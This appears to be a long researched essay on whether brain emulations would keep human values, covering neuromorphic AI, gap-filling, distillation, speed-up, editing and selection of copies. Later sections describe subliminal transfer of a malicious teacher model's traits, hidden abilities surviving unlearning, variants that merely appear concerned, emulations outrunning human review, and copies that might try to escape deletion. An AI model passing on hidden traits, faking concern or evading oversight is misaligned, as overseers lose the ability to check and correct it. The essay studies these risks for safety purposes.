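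A developer who chose which areas to simplify by testing memory, language and reasoning could therefore choose badly. A copy with a poorly modelled hippocampus would fail quickly and the developer would repair it, but one with a poorly modelled ventromedial prefrontal cortex might do well on all three tests. However, these patients lost living tissue, and an approximate model of the area might keep more of its function than an injury does.

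### Neuromorphic AI as the least safe route

Some people worry about emulation research mainly because it could lead to intelligence without human motives. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared three routes to human-level AI: designing it from scratch, emulating a brain, and building neuromorphic AI. He ranked neuromorphic AI as the least safe. Eth (2017) explains in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that such a system would be messier than one designed from scratch, so giving it chosen values would be harder, and that it would lack the compassion an emulation inherits from the person scanned.

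Eth draws this as a J-shaped curve, plotting expected safety against similarity to the human brain. Safety falls at first as designs become more brain-like and messier, then rises steeply near the right-hand end, where the system is similar enough to a person to have a person's values. The curve illustrates an argument and isn't based on data. Today's trained models are also much messier than the designs Bostrom and Eth had in mind, so the left-hand end may now be lower. If the steep rise is correct, though, even a modest loss of similarity from simplifying an emulation could greatly reduce its safety.

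The ranking also affects what research to support. Emulation and neuromorphic AI both need neuroscience and powerful computers, so a push towards one may deliver the other. Suppose that funding emulation research raises the chance that emulation arrives first by $e$, and the chance that neuromorphic AI arrives first by $n$, in both cases at the expense of AI with no parts taken from the brain. If $G$ is the benefit of getting emulation first and $L$ is the harm of getting neuromorphic AI first, the research is worthwhile only if

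$$e\,G>n\,L$$

If neuromorphic AI is ten times as likely a result, getting emulation first has to be worth more than ten times the harm.

### Would partial emulations come first?

In 2026 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who has worked on the theory of AI alignment, argued that $n$ is much larger than $e$. He thinks a true emulation would be very good for humanity, but he is concerned about the years before anyone has one. An emulation needs good models of many things, from the spikes of single neurons to the slow changes behind learning, and some will be far harder to get right than others. So researchers will be able to reproduce some of what makes brains powerful long before they can reproduce a person. He counts even a very accurate long-term model of a single neuron as a partial emulation.

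AI developers could take the working parts of an incomplete emulation and train artificial networks to supply the rest. They would not need the parts that make a person kind. Benson-Tilsen expects emulation research to be harmful if it gets between 5% and 95% of the way to success, and he thinks most projects that make progress will stop in that range.

He considers several ways around this. A secret project might withhold its partial results, but he doubts that one large enough to succeed could avoid leaks for so many years. A team could leave out the slow changes that underlie learning, so that it had no learning rule to leak, but he expects the resulting frozen emulation to be about as useful as a language model. He isn't satisfied with starting with animals either, because while one team worked its way up from a mouse to a human, another could enlarge and train the model of mouse cortex.

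The argument's weak point is that there is little sign so far of its prediction coming true. Benson-Tilsen doesn't think much has passed from neuroscience to AI, and attributes this to how little neuroscience has achieved. That may be right, but it means the prediction is supported mostly by reasoning rather than by evidence. Flourish shows that investors will fund the attempt, but its founders haven't yet had the breakthrough they hope for within five years.

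One objection is that AI companies are making rapid progress without brains, so anything they took from emulation research would hardly matter. Benson-Tilsen answers that people who want emulations to help with AI must think human brains can do something important that AI can't. If so, some partial emulation will probably have that ability first. This answer works well against people who want emulations for their intelligence, but less well against those who want them for their values, because a partial emulation might offer AI companies nothing new while a whole one still offered a trustworthy person. However, the emulated person would also have to be capable enough to make a difference, and on the 2026 memo's forecast, human-level AI will already exist by the time whole emulations arrive.

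### Which research helps emulation more than neuromorphic AI

Eth shares the worry about neuromorphic AI but still wants emulation to come first. He argues that brains tolerate small errors, that psychologists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies, and that an unsafe emulation would find it harder to improve itself quickly than an AI designed from scratch. Emulations of careful, ethical people could then help build more powerful AI safely. The drug and injury studies weaken his first two points, since a chemical or a small lesion can change what people want while leaving them coherent.

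Eth recommends speeding up emulation research only in ways that help emulation more than neuromorphic AI. He suggests developing tiny probes that could record inside living synapses. He thinks a faithful emulation is unlikely without them, while neuromorphic AI might need only the general principles of how the brain works. But the probes would also help neuroscientists find those principles. The benefit therefore depends on emulation gaining more from the probes, and Eth can't show how much more it would gain.

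Byrnes makes a similar case for mapping connections. In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), he argues that a connectome of the cortex mostly shows what a brain has learned and reveals little about how it learned. Researchers already have a vast literature on the cortex and a complete map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, so mapping the rest would add little that AI developers could use. The hypothalamus and brainstem, by contrast, contain hundreds of specific circuits that few people have studied, and a map would show which ones might underlie social drives. Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, also complain that current maps omit the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and sociality.

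Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand the steering regions before they understand the cortex, but thinks the field is doing the reverse. If they understand the cortex first, developers could have a working copy of its learning method and want to make it compassionate, but not know how.

On emulation as a whole, he is closer to Benson-Tilsen than this suggests. He expects brain-like AI to arrive before emulation in almost any scenario, because a developer who understands most of how the brain works can fill the gaps with artificial parts, while an emulation also needs details of the particular person being emulated. He tentatively guesses that any project that simply calls itself emulation research would do more harm than good. A ready-made human connectome might at least shorten the wait between brain-like AI and emulation. Benson-Tilsen is less certain about connectomes than about emulation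 projects as a whole. He gives only a little credence to the idea that mapping connections does more good than harm, and doesn't know whether a project that did nothing else would help AI developers. He doubts that it would help much with alignment, and thinks publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations significantly easier to build.

Their disagreement is therefore mainly about how much a map of connections would reveal. Byrnes seems to have the stronger case on the cortex, since a map made from dead tissue shows a single moment, whereas the learning rule describes change over time. He is less convincing on how much a map would tell us about compassion. Researchers have had the complete wiring of the worm *C. elegans* for decades and still can't fully explain its behaviour, partly because much of its signalling happens outside the synapses. Mapping the receptors as well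 would help, and Byrnes recommends it where possible.

### Building the social drives in

If the danger is intelligence without human drives, a developer could try to put the drives back. Jilk, Herd, Read and O'Reilly proposed this in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* (2017). They argue that it is reasonable to assume a system will think and feel as people do if it imitates the essential computations of the human mind, although this assumption is usually a mistake for AI. We could then use what we know about people to predict how such a system would behave and to make it safer. They suggest giving it basic drives that promote social interaction.

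They also argue that these drives may be essential for developing human abilities. Children learn language and much else because they want to be with other people and pay attention to them. If neuromorphic AI needs the same motivation, a developer who left it out would get a less capable product and have a commercial reason to add it. Byrnes disagrees about most social drives, but says a developer may need to build in some attention to human speech and activity.

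But a system could want company without caring what happens to the people who provide it. It could learn language from a drive to attract attention, as a charming and ruthless person might, so the drives that help it learn might not make it safe. Byrnes thinks people could deliberately build in sympathy or guilt, but only if neuroscientists find out how they work and then persuade developers to include them. The system would also have to be able to learn from these drives. The two patients injured in infancy presumably had ordinary social drives and loving families, but still grew up without much of a conscience.

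## Replacing parts of the emulation with trained networks

A developer who keeps every region of the brain still needs numbers that the scan doesn't show, such as how strongly one type of neuron drives another. Machine learning can supply these numbers by adjusting them until the model works. This is called gap-filling, and it makes an emulation cheaper to build. A developer can also make a finished emulation cheaper to run by training a much smaller network to imitate it, which is called distillation.

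Both practices give us less reason to expect human values, because part of the result comes from training and not from anyone's brain. How much less depends largely on what the training optimizes for.

### How gap-filling works

The most developed example is Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues' model of motion vision in the fruit fly, described in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024). They started with a wiring diagram of 64 types of neuron and tiled it across the eye to get 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. The diagram gave the number of synapses in each connection, and data on neurotransmitters and receptors indicated which connections excite or inhibit. Neither source showed how quickly each neuron responds, its resting voltage, or how strong a single synapse is.

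To limit the number of unknowns, the team assumed that all neurons of a type are alike. The strength of the connection from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$ is then

$$w_{ij}=\sigma\,\alpha\,N_{ij}$$

Here $N_{ij}$ is the number of synapses, $\sigma$ is $+1$ for excitation and $-1$ for inhibition, and $\alpha$ is the unknown strength of one synapse, which is the same for every connection between the same two cell types. That left 734 unknown numbers, compared with more than a million without the wiring diagram.

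The team then trained the model to detect motion in clips from an animated film. They fed the clips to the model's light-sensing cells, and a small decoding network turned the activity of the later neurons into an estimate of the motion. A training program measured the error and slightly adjusted all the unknown numbers, including the decoder's, to reduce it. After many repetitions, the simulated fly circuit could detect motion, even though the team had used no recordings from living flies.

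Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 such models and checked them against 26 earlier studies of real flies. For 32 of the cell types, biologists already knew whether the cell responds more to light or to dark. The models' median prediction was right for all 32, and the best single model was right for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, detect motion. Models with the right wiring but random settings predicted responses to light and dark well but responses to the direction of motion badly, so training improved the motion predictions.

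### Similar scores from different circuits

The 50 models did not all find the same solution. In real flies, the neurons called T4c respond to upward motion. The models fell into three groups:

| What T4c neurons detect in the model | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No particular direction | 5.357 |

Models with up and down reversed did only 0.4% worse than the correct ones, probably because the decoder can learn to read a reversed neuron. The correct group still had the lowest task error, and Lappalainen and colleagues suggested using that error to pick out the most realistic models. But when another team retrained such models under nominally identical conditions, the group with the lowest error often didn't match real flies (*Reproducibility and model-selection stability in connectome-constrained circuit modeling*).

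In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2024), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used an artificial "teacher" network to stand for the brain, and trained a "student" with the same wiring but unknown settings for its neurons and synapses. They found that wiring and task together often don't determine the activity, so a student can do the teacher's task with different internal activity. Recordings from a few of the teacher's neurons could remove the ambiguity, and their theory helps choose which neurons to record.

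A connectome also reveals more about a network's activity when the neurons are sparsely connected. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. When they knew only which connections existed, the trained copy's activity correlated with the original's at 0.85 if 10% of the possible connections were present, but at only 0.38 if 80% were. When they also had rough estimates of the connections' strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density. This is good news for emulation, because real brains are sparsely connected and the number and size of the synapses between two neurons give some idea of how strong their connection is.

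The fly team's main simplification was to treat all neurons of a type as alike. This makes sense for a fly's visual system, which is highly regular, but it is less clear that it would work for a person. In a human cortex, experience changes individual connections, and a model that gave them a shared strength would erase some of what the person had learned, unless the scan recorded the differences.

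Training can also hide mistakes in the scan. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) compares nine versions of the wiring of one small circuit, from four flies. Some versions come from the same fly and differ only in how software detected the synapses or how much people had corrected the result. The paper trains a model on each version to track the fly's heading, then moves the trained settings to another version without retraining. Differences in reconstruction were enough to break the models. Settings that work on a faulty wiring diagram may therefore be partly compensating for its faults, and good performance would hide the errors in both the wiring and the settings.

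### Benson-Tilsen's objection

Benson-Tilsen argues that whenever a project fills gaps by training a model to function, it "degrades its safety case", because the parts that training adds don't come from a human brain. Many mechanisms will make a model work, so training will usually find a nonhuman one before it finds the human one. It is also much easier to measure whether a system is useful than whether it is human or good. He imagines a copy that behaves just like a person over 30 seconds but slowly becomes more alien as it learns, because engineers trained its learning method only to be about as effective as human learning.

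The fly models show how training for a task can miss something a real animal does. Flies turn when they see a stationary pattern of repeated dark-to-light gradients, as if it were moving. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) showed the 50 models this pattern and its mirror image, and had predicted that at least 35 would respond as flies do. Three did so for each version, and none did for both. Seeing motion that isn't there doesn't help with detecting real motion, so the training may have removed the illusion, but Dhawan's experiments don't establish this.

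Some human values could be lost in the same way. A test of a man's work would not show whether he keeps a promise to a friend who has died. An emulation of him whose gaps were filled by training for productivity might do his job perfectly but feel no obligation to the friend.

The size of the gap matters, though. The fly team tuned 734 numbers within equations that describe neurons, which limits how strange the resulting mechanism can be. A developer who replaces the brain's whole learning process with a flexible trained network, as one speaker at the 2023 workshop suggested, leaves far more to training. Benson-Tilsen's example fits that approach much better than it fits the work of Lappalainen and colleagues.

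### Training on recorded activity

A developer could answer the objection by fitting the model's unknown parameters to recordings of real neurons instead of training it to be useful. A mechanism whose activity didn't match the recordings would then score badly even if it worked well.

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested this idea. Nobody knows the true mechanism in a living brain, so the researchers used a simulated larval zebrafish in which they could inspect everything. They recorded 400 seconds of activity from its 36-unit visual circuit while the fish watched moving patterns. An AI system then wrote and improved hundreds of programs to predict that activity. The training data covered three combinations of movement in front of the two eyes, and the researchers held back a fourth as a test.

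The best program's errors on the familiar patterns were almost ten times smaller than those of standard forecasting methods, but it did far worse on the fourth pattern. The team examined the program and found that it made little use of the connections that carry information from the eyes to one group of neurons. It relied instead on connections within that group that don't exist in the fish.

They then repeated the search with a wiring diagram that showed which connections exist but not how strong they are. The best program from this search performed much better on the new pattern. It also recovered which connections excite and which inhibit, along with their relative strengths, and its overall error in estimating how units affect each other was more than 30 times smaller.

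So the objection holds even for recorded activity if the model can use any mechanism, but it is much weaker if the model must also match the wiring. An emulation project would have the wiring from its scan but would lack most of the activity recordings, whereas Lueckmann and colleagues could observe every unit without noise.

*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained RNNs* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model fitted to only some of a network's neurons can end up with the wrong mechanism. In one simulation, the original network held a memory by passing activity along a chain, with no single pattern lasting very long. A model fitted to a fraction of its neurons reproduced their activity but, because of the missing neurons, appeared to hold the memory in one pattern that decayed about 70 times more slowly than any other. Researchers have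 used similar fits to argue that persistent patterns in the hypothalamus underlie aggression and mating. If an emulation acquired a false persistent pattern for aggression, it might stay angry long after the original person would have calmed down.

This is consistent with Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's finding that a few recordings can be enough, because their student network already had the teacher's wiring, while the model in this study had to infer its connections from the recordings.

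A model can have the right internal state and still be wrong about how that state will change. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) trained networks on the current and voltage of one simulated neuron, whose behaviour depends on three hidden variables. With familiar kinds of stimulation, they could read those variables from a small trained network almost perfectly, with an average $R^2$ of 0.995, where 1 is a perfect match. With unfamiliar kinds, the average fell to 0.38, though a larger network reached 0.84. In some tests, the network's hidden variables had nearly the right values but changed at the wrong rates.

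This matters because Benson-Tilsen's example is about rates of change. Recorded activity can in principle answer his objection for the fast workings of a brain, but mostly not for learning, because nobody has recordings of a person's connections changing over months or years. A network that fills in for learning would have to be trained toward something easier to measure, and the easiest is whether the copy learns well.

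A project from the 2023 workshop would be an inexpensive way to study the problem. According to Foresight Institute, the group proposed to take an artificial network, delete the kinds of information that a brain scan misses, and see how much of its function machine learning could restore. The work would need one machine-learning engineer, one imaging researcher and perhaps six months. If the group used a language model with known preferences, they could also check whether restoring its abilities restored those preferences.

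### Distilling a finished emulation

Distillation starts where gap-filling ends, with an emulation that runs. The developer puts it in many situations and records what it says and does, and perhaps its internal activity too. A smaller network, the student, receives the same inputs. Training adjusts the student to reduce a total error such as

$$L=\sum_t\Big[D\big(y^{\text{em}}_t,\,y^{\text{st}}_t\big)+\lambda\,\big\lVert h^{\text{em}}_t-P\,h^{\text{st}}_t\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

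where $y$ is the output at time $t$, $h$ is the internal activity, $D$ measures how different the two outputs are, and $P$ translates the student's activity into the emulation's. If $\lambda=0$, the student only has to match behaviour. What comes out is a network that responds like the emulation in situations resembling those in the training data. It has no neurons that correspond to the person's, so it is a simulation and no longer an emulation.

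Replacing parts of the emulation with trained networks could greatly reduce the computation it needs. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second are enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. The biophysical estimate for an emulation is 1.4 × 10¹⁹, or 14,000 times as many. Event-driven updating would reduce this to about 3 × 10¹⁷, still 300 times Carlsmith's figure.

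At 10¹⁵ operations a second, the student would need about 15 H100s for the arithmetic. They would cost $30 an hour, compared with $80,000 for the emulation at the same rate. But 15 H100s hold only 1.2 terabytes, and the emulation takes up 3.5 petabytes, so the student would have to fit into about one three-thousandth of the memory. Carlsmith was estimating the computation needed to match a brain's abilities, and he did not claim that the same amount could reproduce a particular person. General skills might well fit, since language models store a great deal of knowledge in about a terabyte, but nobody knows how much of a person's character would.

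### Why years are harder to imitate than seconds

A year of recordings contains 31.5 million examples of what the emulation does in one second, but only one example of how it changes over a year. The student network therefore has plenty of data for learning to finish a sentence as the person would, but almost none for learning how the person responds to a long illness or a gradual betrayal.

Small errors also accumulate. Suppose that in each conversation there is a probability $\varepsilon$ that the student does something the emulation wouldn't have done, and that this takes it into situations the training never covered, where it keeps going wrong. As long as $\varepsilon T$ is small, the expected number of conversations that go wrong out of $T$ is about

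$$\frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, the student gets on average about 0.05 conversations wrong in its first 10 and about 5 in its first 100. The approximation no longer holds for the first 1,000, where the exact average is about 370 wrong. A test of ten conversations would almost certainly find no errors.

This model is pessimistic, because a student may recover from a mistake. The developer can also let the student act, put the emulation in the situations the student reaches, and record what the emulation does there. This method works well in robotics and would help here. But it requires running the emulation again each time, which takes a lot of compute, and it corrects behaviour in particular situations more easily than it corrects how the student learns.

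### A mouse learned from video

One group at the 2023 workshop proposed to skip the emulation and model a mouse directly from its behaviour. Their project, "Lo-Fi Mouse Uploads", would record extensive video and audio of a mouse throughout its life, then use machine learning to find the structure of an artificial network that behaves like it. The group would compare this virtual twin with a real two-year-old mouse on tasks new to both, and scan the mouse's connectome to check that the two were functionally equivalent. They estimated the cost at about $10 million and hoped to succeed without first fully understanding how the brain works.

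Two years is short enough to record almost completely, so the project would partly avoid the problem of learning slow changes from brief recordings. Testing on new tasks is also right, because the best program did so badly on unfamiliar patterns in the simulated zebrafish. The connectome scan is harder to make sense of, because a wiring diagram can't easily confirm that the network is equivalent to the mouse's brain if the network has no parts that match the mouse's neurons. The scan would be more useful as a constraint during training, which is how Lueckmann and colleagues used theirs.

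The method would probably work less well for a person than for a mouse. A mouse's behavior shows much of what it cares about, but a person can resent a colleague for years without showing it. A network trained on video of that person would have better data than the language model trained on a diary, but it would likewise fill gaps in the data with invented details.

### What the training data would cost the emulation

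Distilling a person takes a great deal of that person's time. An emulation that speaks 16,000 words a day would need about 170 years to produce a billion words, which is a small amount of data for training a language model. At about $700 million a year, that would cost about $120 billion. Starting from an existing language model would reduce the speech needed, and recording internal activity would yield far more data per hour, but a developer would probably still want many years of experience from many copies.

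Each of those copies may be conscious. At the workshop, the philosopher Robert Long presented emulations as an easy case for AI welfare because they are so like us. Foresight Institute's account of the workshop lists the mistreatment of conscious emulations among participants' main ethical concerns. An emulation used for distillation could spend its whole existence answering questions, and the developer might then reset it to answer more.

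Gentle training data would not solve the problem, because a student learns how a person behaves under threat only if the data contain threats. Someone therefore has to frighten the emulation, humiliate it, or offer it power over people it hates. If the developer refuses to do this, the student will have to extrapolate from other data in those situations. The developer could instead ask the emulation what it would do, but people are often wrong about how they would behave when afraid.

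### Which traits a student inherits

Nobody has distilled an emulation, but researchers have studied which traits pass from one language model to another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) made a teacher model favour owls, had it write nothing but sequences of numbers, and removed any that broke the required format. A student model trained on the numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that training had made malicious. Its student gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, even though the team had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

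The effect almost disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation explains why a common origin matters. Suppose that both start with the same connection strengths, and that acquiring a trait shifts the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On input $x$, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J(x)\,\Delta_T$, where $J(x)$ describes how the output depends on each connection. A small training step that reduces the squared difference shifts the student by an amount $\Delta_S$ for which

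$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\;\propto\;\sum_x\big\lVert J(x)\,\Delta_T\big\rVert^2\;\ge\;0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, and normally moves towards it, whatever the inputs are about. If the two networks start out different, the same change in connections has different effects in each, and the result no longer holds.

Subliminal learning suggests that distillation can pass on a teacher's values through data that never mention them, if the student and teacher have a common origin. A small network that begins with random connections has no common origin with a human brain, so it could learn only from what the emulation's outputs and activity reveal. The closest thing to a common origin would be a student made by pruning the emulation itself and retraining it to match the full version. That might preserve unmentioned traits better, but it would save much less computation.

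Even with a common origin, the effect is fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a few places in the data where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it.

Developers sometimes train a language model to stop showing a dangerous ability, but the ability usually survives underneath, and a little further training brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) took models trained this way and used their outputs to train randomly initialised networks, which had no common origin with the originals. These students picked up the visible behaviour, but the hidden ability was much harder to revive in them.

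For that purpose, the loss is an advantage. A distilled copy of an ordinary man might likewise lack a capacity for cruelty that he never showed during the recordings. It would also lose any virtues he hadn't shown. If nothing in the training data called for courage, there would be no particular reason to expect the copy to be brave, and how it behaved when courage was needed would depend on its design and whatever else it had learned.

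## Running faster, editing, and selecting among copies

Pruning, freezing and distilling all make an emulation cheaper to run. A developer could also try to get more work out of each one by running it faster than a human brain, editing it to be more productive, or making many altered copies and keeping the best.

### What limits the speed

An emulation spread over thousands of chips advances in steps of 100 microseconds of simulated time. Before any chip can start the next step, every chip has to finish its share of the current one and receive data on which neurons on other chips have fired. At $N$ times human speed, the machine has $100/N$ microseconds to complete each step.

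The 2026 memo works out the consequences for 20,000 H100s, a count based on the assumption that developers have already pruned about half of the synapses. Each chip then holds 4.3 million neurons, and the arithmetic for each step takes about 11 microseconds.

| Speed | Time for each step | Left for synapses and communication |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 100 microseconds | 89 microseconds |
| 5 times | 20 microseconds | 9 microseconds |
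| 10 times | 10 microseconds | None |
| 100 times | 1 microsecond | None (one message between chips and back takes about this long) |

The memo concludes that five times human speed is plausible and ten times unlikely. The limit depends on the number of chips and the length of each simulated time step. An unpruned emulation on 40,000 H100s would have half as many neurons on each chip as one on 20,000, which at ten times human speed would leave about 4 microseconds per step for everything else. If the simulation needs steps of 0.03 milliseconds to reproduce the shape of a spike accurately, as one detailed model did, 20,000 chips can't reach even three times human speed.

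In *The Age of Em*, a book about an economy run by emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects a typical emulation to run at 1,000 times human speed on hardware designed for the purpose. Each simulation step would then last a ten-millionth of a second, in which light travels 30 metres. Chips would have to finish the arithmetic in that time, but they wouldn't have to exchange every spike that quickly, because a real spike takes time to travel along its axon. Nobody has built anything close to such an emulation.

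### More years between checks

Speed alone need not lower an emulation's fidelity. The program calculates the same steps in the same order, and if the simulated body and surroundings speed up too, the emulation cannot notice the change.

Up to the limit, running an emulation faster also adds little to its hourly cost, because at human speed the chips that hold it in memory are idle for most of each step. If an emulation costs $80,000 an hour, running it at five times human speed cuts the cost to $16,000 per hour of its own experience. Its developer would therefore have a strong reason to run it as fast as possible.

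An emulation's values change with the time it lives through, but the people checking them live at human speed. In the earlier example of a faulty learning rule with no regulation, a connection became more than twice as strong as it should be after three years. At five times human speed, that takes seven months, and at 1,000 times, it takes 26 hours. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation reviewed monthly would live for 83 years between reviews.

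Supervisors could schedule reviews by how much time the emulation has experienced instead of by calendar time. But to an emulation running 1,000 times faster than its interviewer, a question that takes a minute to ask would last almost 17 hours. The developer would have to either slow the emulation down for the interview, which wastes expensive hardware, or let other fast emulations conduct it, and their values may have changed too.

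Developers might also simplify neurons for speed, even when they have no financial reason to. Replacing five-compartment neurons with point neurons barely lowers the hourly bill, but the arithmetic for five-compartment neurons takes too long to allow ten times human speed. If a point neuron needed a tenth as much arithmetic, that time would fall from 11 microseconds to about one. Longer time steps would also help, but they would introduce false synchrony.

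### Edits meant to raise output

A developer edits an emulation by changing numbers in the model, such as how strongly a type of receptor acts in one brain region. This resembles giving a drug, except that the developer can target particular cells and go back to a saved copy.

A sleeping worker produces nothing, but brains use sleep to consolidate what they have learned. Developers could avoid the lost time without editing out the need for sleep. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander, reviewing Hanson's book in *Book Review* (2016), gives the example of a surgeon whose operations don't depend on remembering yesterday's. The developer lets the emulated surgeon sleep well once and then saves her. Whenever the working copy gets tired, the developer deletes it after the current operation and starts a fresh one from the saved state. The same method removes the need for holidays. Each copy still has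 the original surgeon's brain, and none runs long enough for her values to drift.

Work that takes weeks to learn needs a long-lasting emulation, which developers would have more reason to edit. They might want it to concentrate for longer or feel less boredom or distress. Suppose an emulated insurance assessor works more slowly because turning down sick people upsets her. Reducing her distress would let her close more cases, but it might also remove part of what stops her from rejecting a valid claim. Doctors face a similar problem with drugs that affect mood, but they are at least trying to help the patient.

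In a passage that Hanson quotes in *Alexander on Age of Em*, Alexander expects such edits to go too far, with emulations "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". Hanson answers that this underrates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. He argues that breaks make workers more productive even when motivation isn't the problem, that a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities, and that people who focus only on their task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships.

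That fairly describes a long career, but it fits badly with the rest of Hanson's forecast. In *The Age of Em*, most of the work is done by copies that exist for less than a working day, many of them for about an hour. A copy that lasts only a few hours has no use for office friendships. Hanson's argument therefore gives the developer a reason to leave the long-lived original intact, but little reason to do the same for the copies made from it.

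### Improving a brain without understanding it

Hanson also expects emulations to stay human because brains are too hard to redesign. He thinks developers will find only "a limited set of tweaks", though by this he means as many as a thousand useful ones. In a mailing-list debate, *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), he compares the brain to old financial software that has grown tangled and for which we have only the machine code. Even someone with dozens of such programs would struggle to derive a clean, general design. He also compares ageing minds to old software, which programmers have had little success in making young again.

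His opponent in the debate, Rafal Smigrodzki, replied that brains are far more modular than this. A few hundred electrodes and some signal processing can already move a limb while bypassing the cerebellum and spinal cord. With access to every cell, he argued, an emulation could keep its most important memories and attitudes and delete the rest. Hanson said that one such example doesn't show that brains are more modular than ordinary software. The evidence from brain injuries and drugs supports him on values. If a person's decency depends on the prefrontal cortex, the hypothalamus and the chemistry connecting them, there may be no separate set of attitudes to keep.

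But a developer could improve an emulation without understanding it. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests altering copies in ways that mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most altered copies would probably be impaired or mentally ill, but a few might be more productive. The developer would keep those and delete the rest. Brains themselves evolved through variation and selection, without anyone understanding how they worked. The brain's tolerance of injury also suggests that some random changes would leave a working mind.

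The tangle that makes brains hard to redesign also makes this method dangerous for values, because an edit that works for unknown reasons may have other effects that nobody knows about. In *Ems Give Longer Human Legacy*, Hanson himself expects emulations to look for ways to take brain emulations apart and modify them, and to have more success than humans would have had. He also assumes in his book that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. If human-level AI comes first, as the 2026 memo predicts, it could help find edits that human neuroscientists would have missed.

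For now, the price of running an emulation would limit the search, though the search would get cheaper as emulations do. Testing one variant over an eight-hour working day would take 1.6 hours at five times human speed and cost $128,000. A single machine could test 100 variants in a week for about $13 million, which a large company could afford. Testing a million variants, the upper end of what Shulman has in mind, would cost $128 billion.

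### Keeping the best of a hundred

A small example shows how selection for output could erode values by accident. A developer makes 100 variants of an emulation by random edits, measures how much work each one does, and keeps the most productive. Suppose that output and concern for other people each follow a bell curve across the variants, and that their correlation is $r=-0.1$. This number is invented, and a correlation so weak would be hard to notice. The best of 100 is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean in output, so its expected concern, relative to the mean, is

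$$r\times 2.51\approx -0.25\ \text{standard deviations}$$

If the developer then makes 100 new variants of the winner, with as much variation as before, and does this ten times in all, the expected loss is about 2.5 standard deviations.

The standard deviations here measure differences among variants, not among people, so the fall of 2.5 in concern may be less catastrophic than it sounds. Over the same ten rounds, output would rise by 25 standard deviations. If the variants differed as much as people do, this would produce a worker far more productive than anyone who has ever lived, which is hard to believe. If they differed only a tenth as much, output would rise by 2.5 human standard deviations and concern would fall by 0.25. With this correlation, the developer gives up a tenth as much concern as they gain in output, as long as both traits vary on the same scale.

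At first, chance affects the winner's concern more than the correlation does. The winner's concern can fall almost anywhere in the range of the variants, so after one round it has a 40% chance of being above average. The random changes partly cancel over many rounds, but after ten their combined size is still typically 3.1 standard deviations, larger than the expected loss. So even if output and concern were unrelated, selecting only for output could leave an emulation with very different values, because nothing would keep its concern from drifting.

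The example rests on assumptions that could be wrong. The useful edits might run out after two or three rounds. A day's output might be partly luck, and if luck accounted for half of the variation in the measurements, the loss per round would fall to about 0.18. The correlation could also be positive. Hanson expects the most productive emulations to be unusually agreeable and conscientious, and if concern for others went with those traits, selection would increase it. But he is describing differences between people, and the differences that random edits produce in one person's brain may follow another pattern.

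The developer could also select for both traits by keeping the most productive variant among those at least as concerned for others as the average. This would keep concern from falling and reduce the gain in output per round by only 14%, from 2.51 to about 2.16 standard deviations. But it requires a good measure of concern. With a poor one, the developer would also keep variants that had merely become better at appearing concerned.

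Some selection would happen before any copying. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), expects developers to choose "robot-like humans" to emulate. Unlike repeated editing, this can shift values only so far, because the choice happens once and the result is still a real person. With the same correlation of −0.1 between productivity and concern for others, the most productive of a million people would on average be about half a standard deviation below the mean in concern for others, as plenty of decent people are.

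### Copies that sacrifice themselves

Shulman's main concern is the kind of group such a process would produce. He predicts "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Shulman's argument starts with the gain from deleting copies freely. A developer saves an emulation's state regularly, finds the moment when it worked best, and starts a copy from that moment for each short task. Shulman thinks this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The method works smoothly only if the copies don't mind being deleted. An emulation that wanted to survive would try to escape, while a member of a superorganism would let the next copy replace it.

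Some people might accept such an arrangement already. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third of the philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a traveller survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. People who don't share that view might still die for a cause, as soldiers do. Developers could start with people like these, then test many copies for loyalty in staged situations and use the best as the template for the next generation. Because such groups would get more done with the same hardware, Shulman expects them to outcompete emulations that care about their own survival.

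Like resetting a frozen emulation, this prevents the group's values from drifting. Shulman suggests that teams of such copies could even enforce treaties between countries that distrust each other. But resetting preserves whatever values the template has, including bad ones, and he warns that the same method could staff a permanent dictatorship. The template also changes with each generation. He expects that strong competition might force developers to adopt edits that raise output even if they also raise the risk of insanity or changed values. He advises choosing, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, so that any superorganisms that follow have more humane values.

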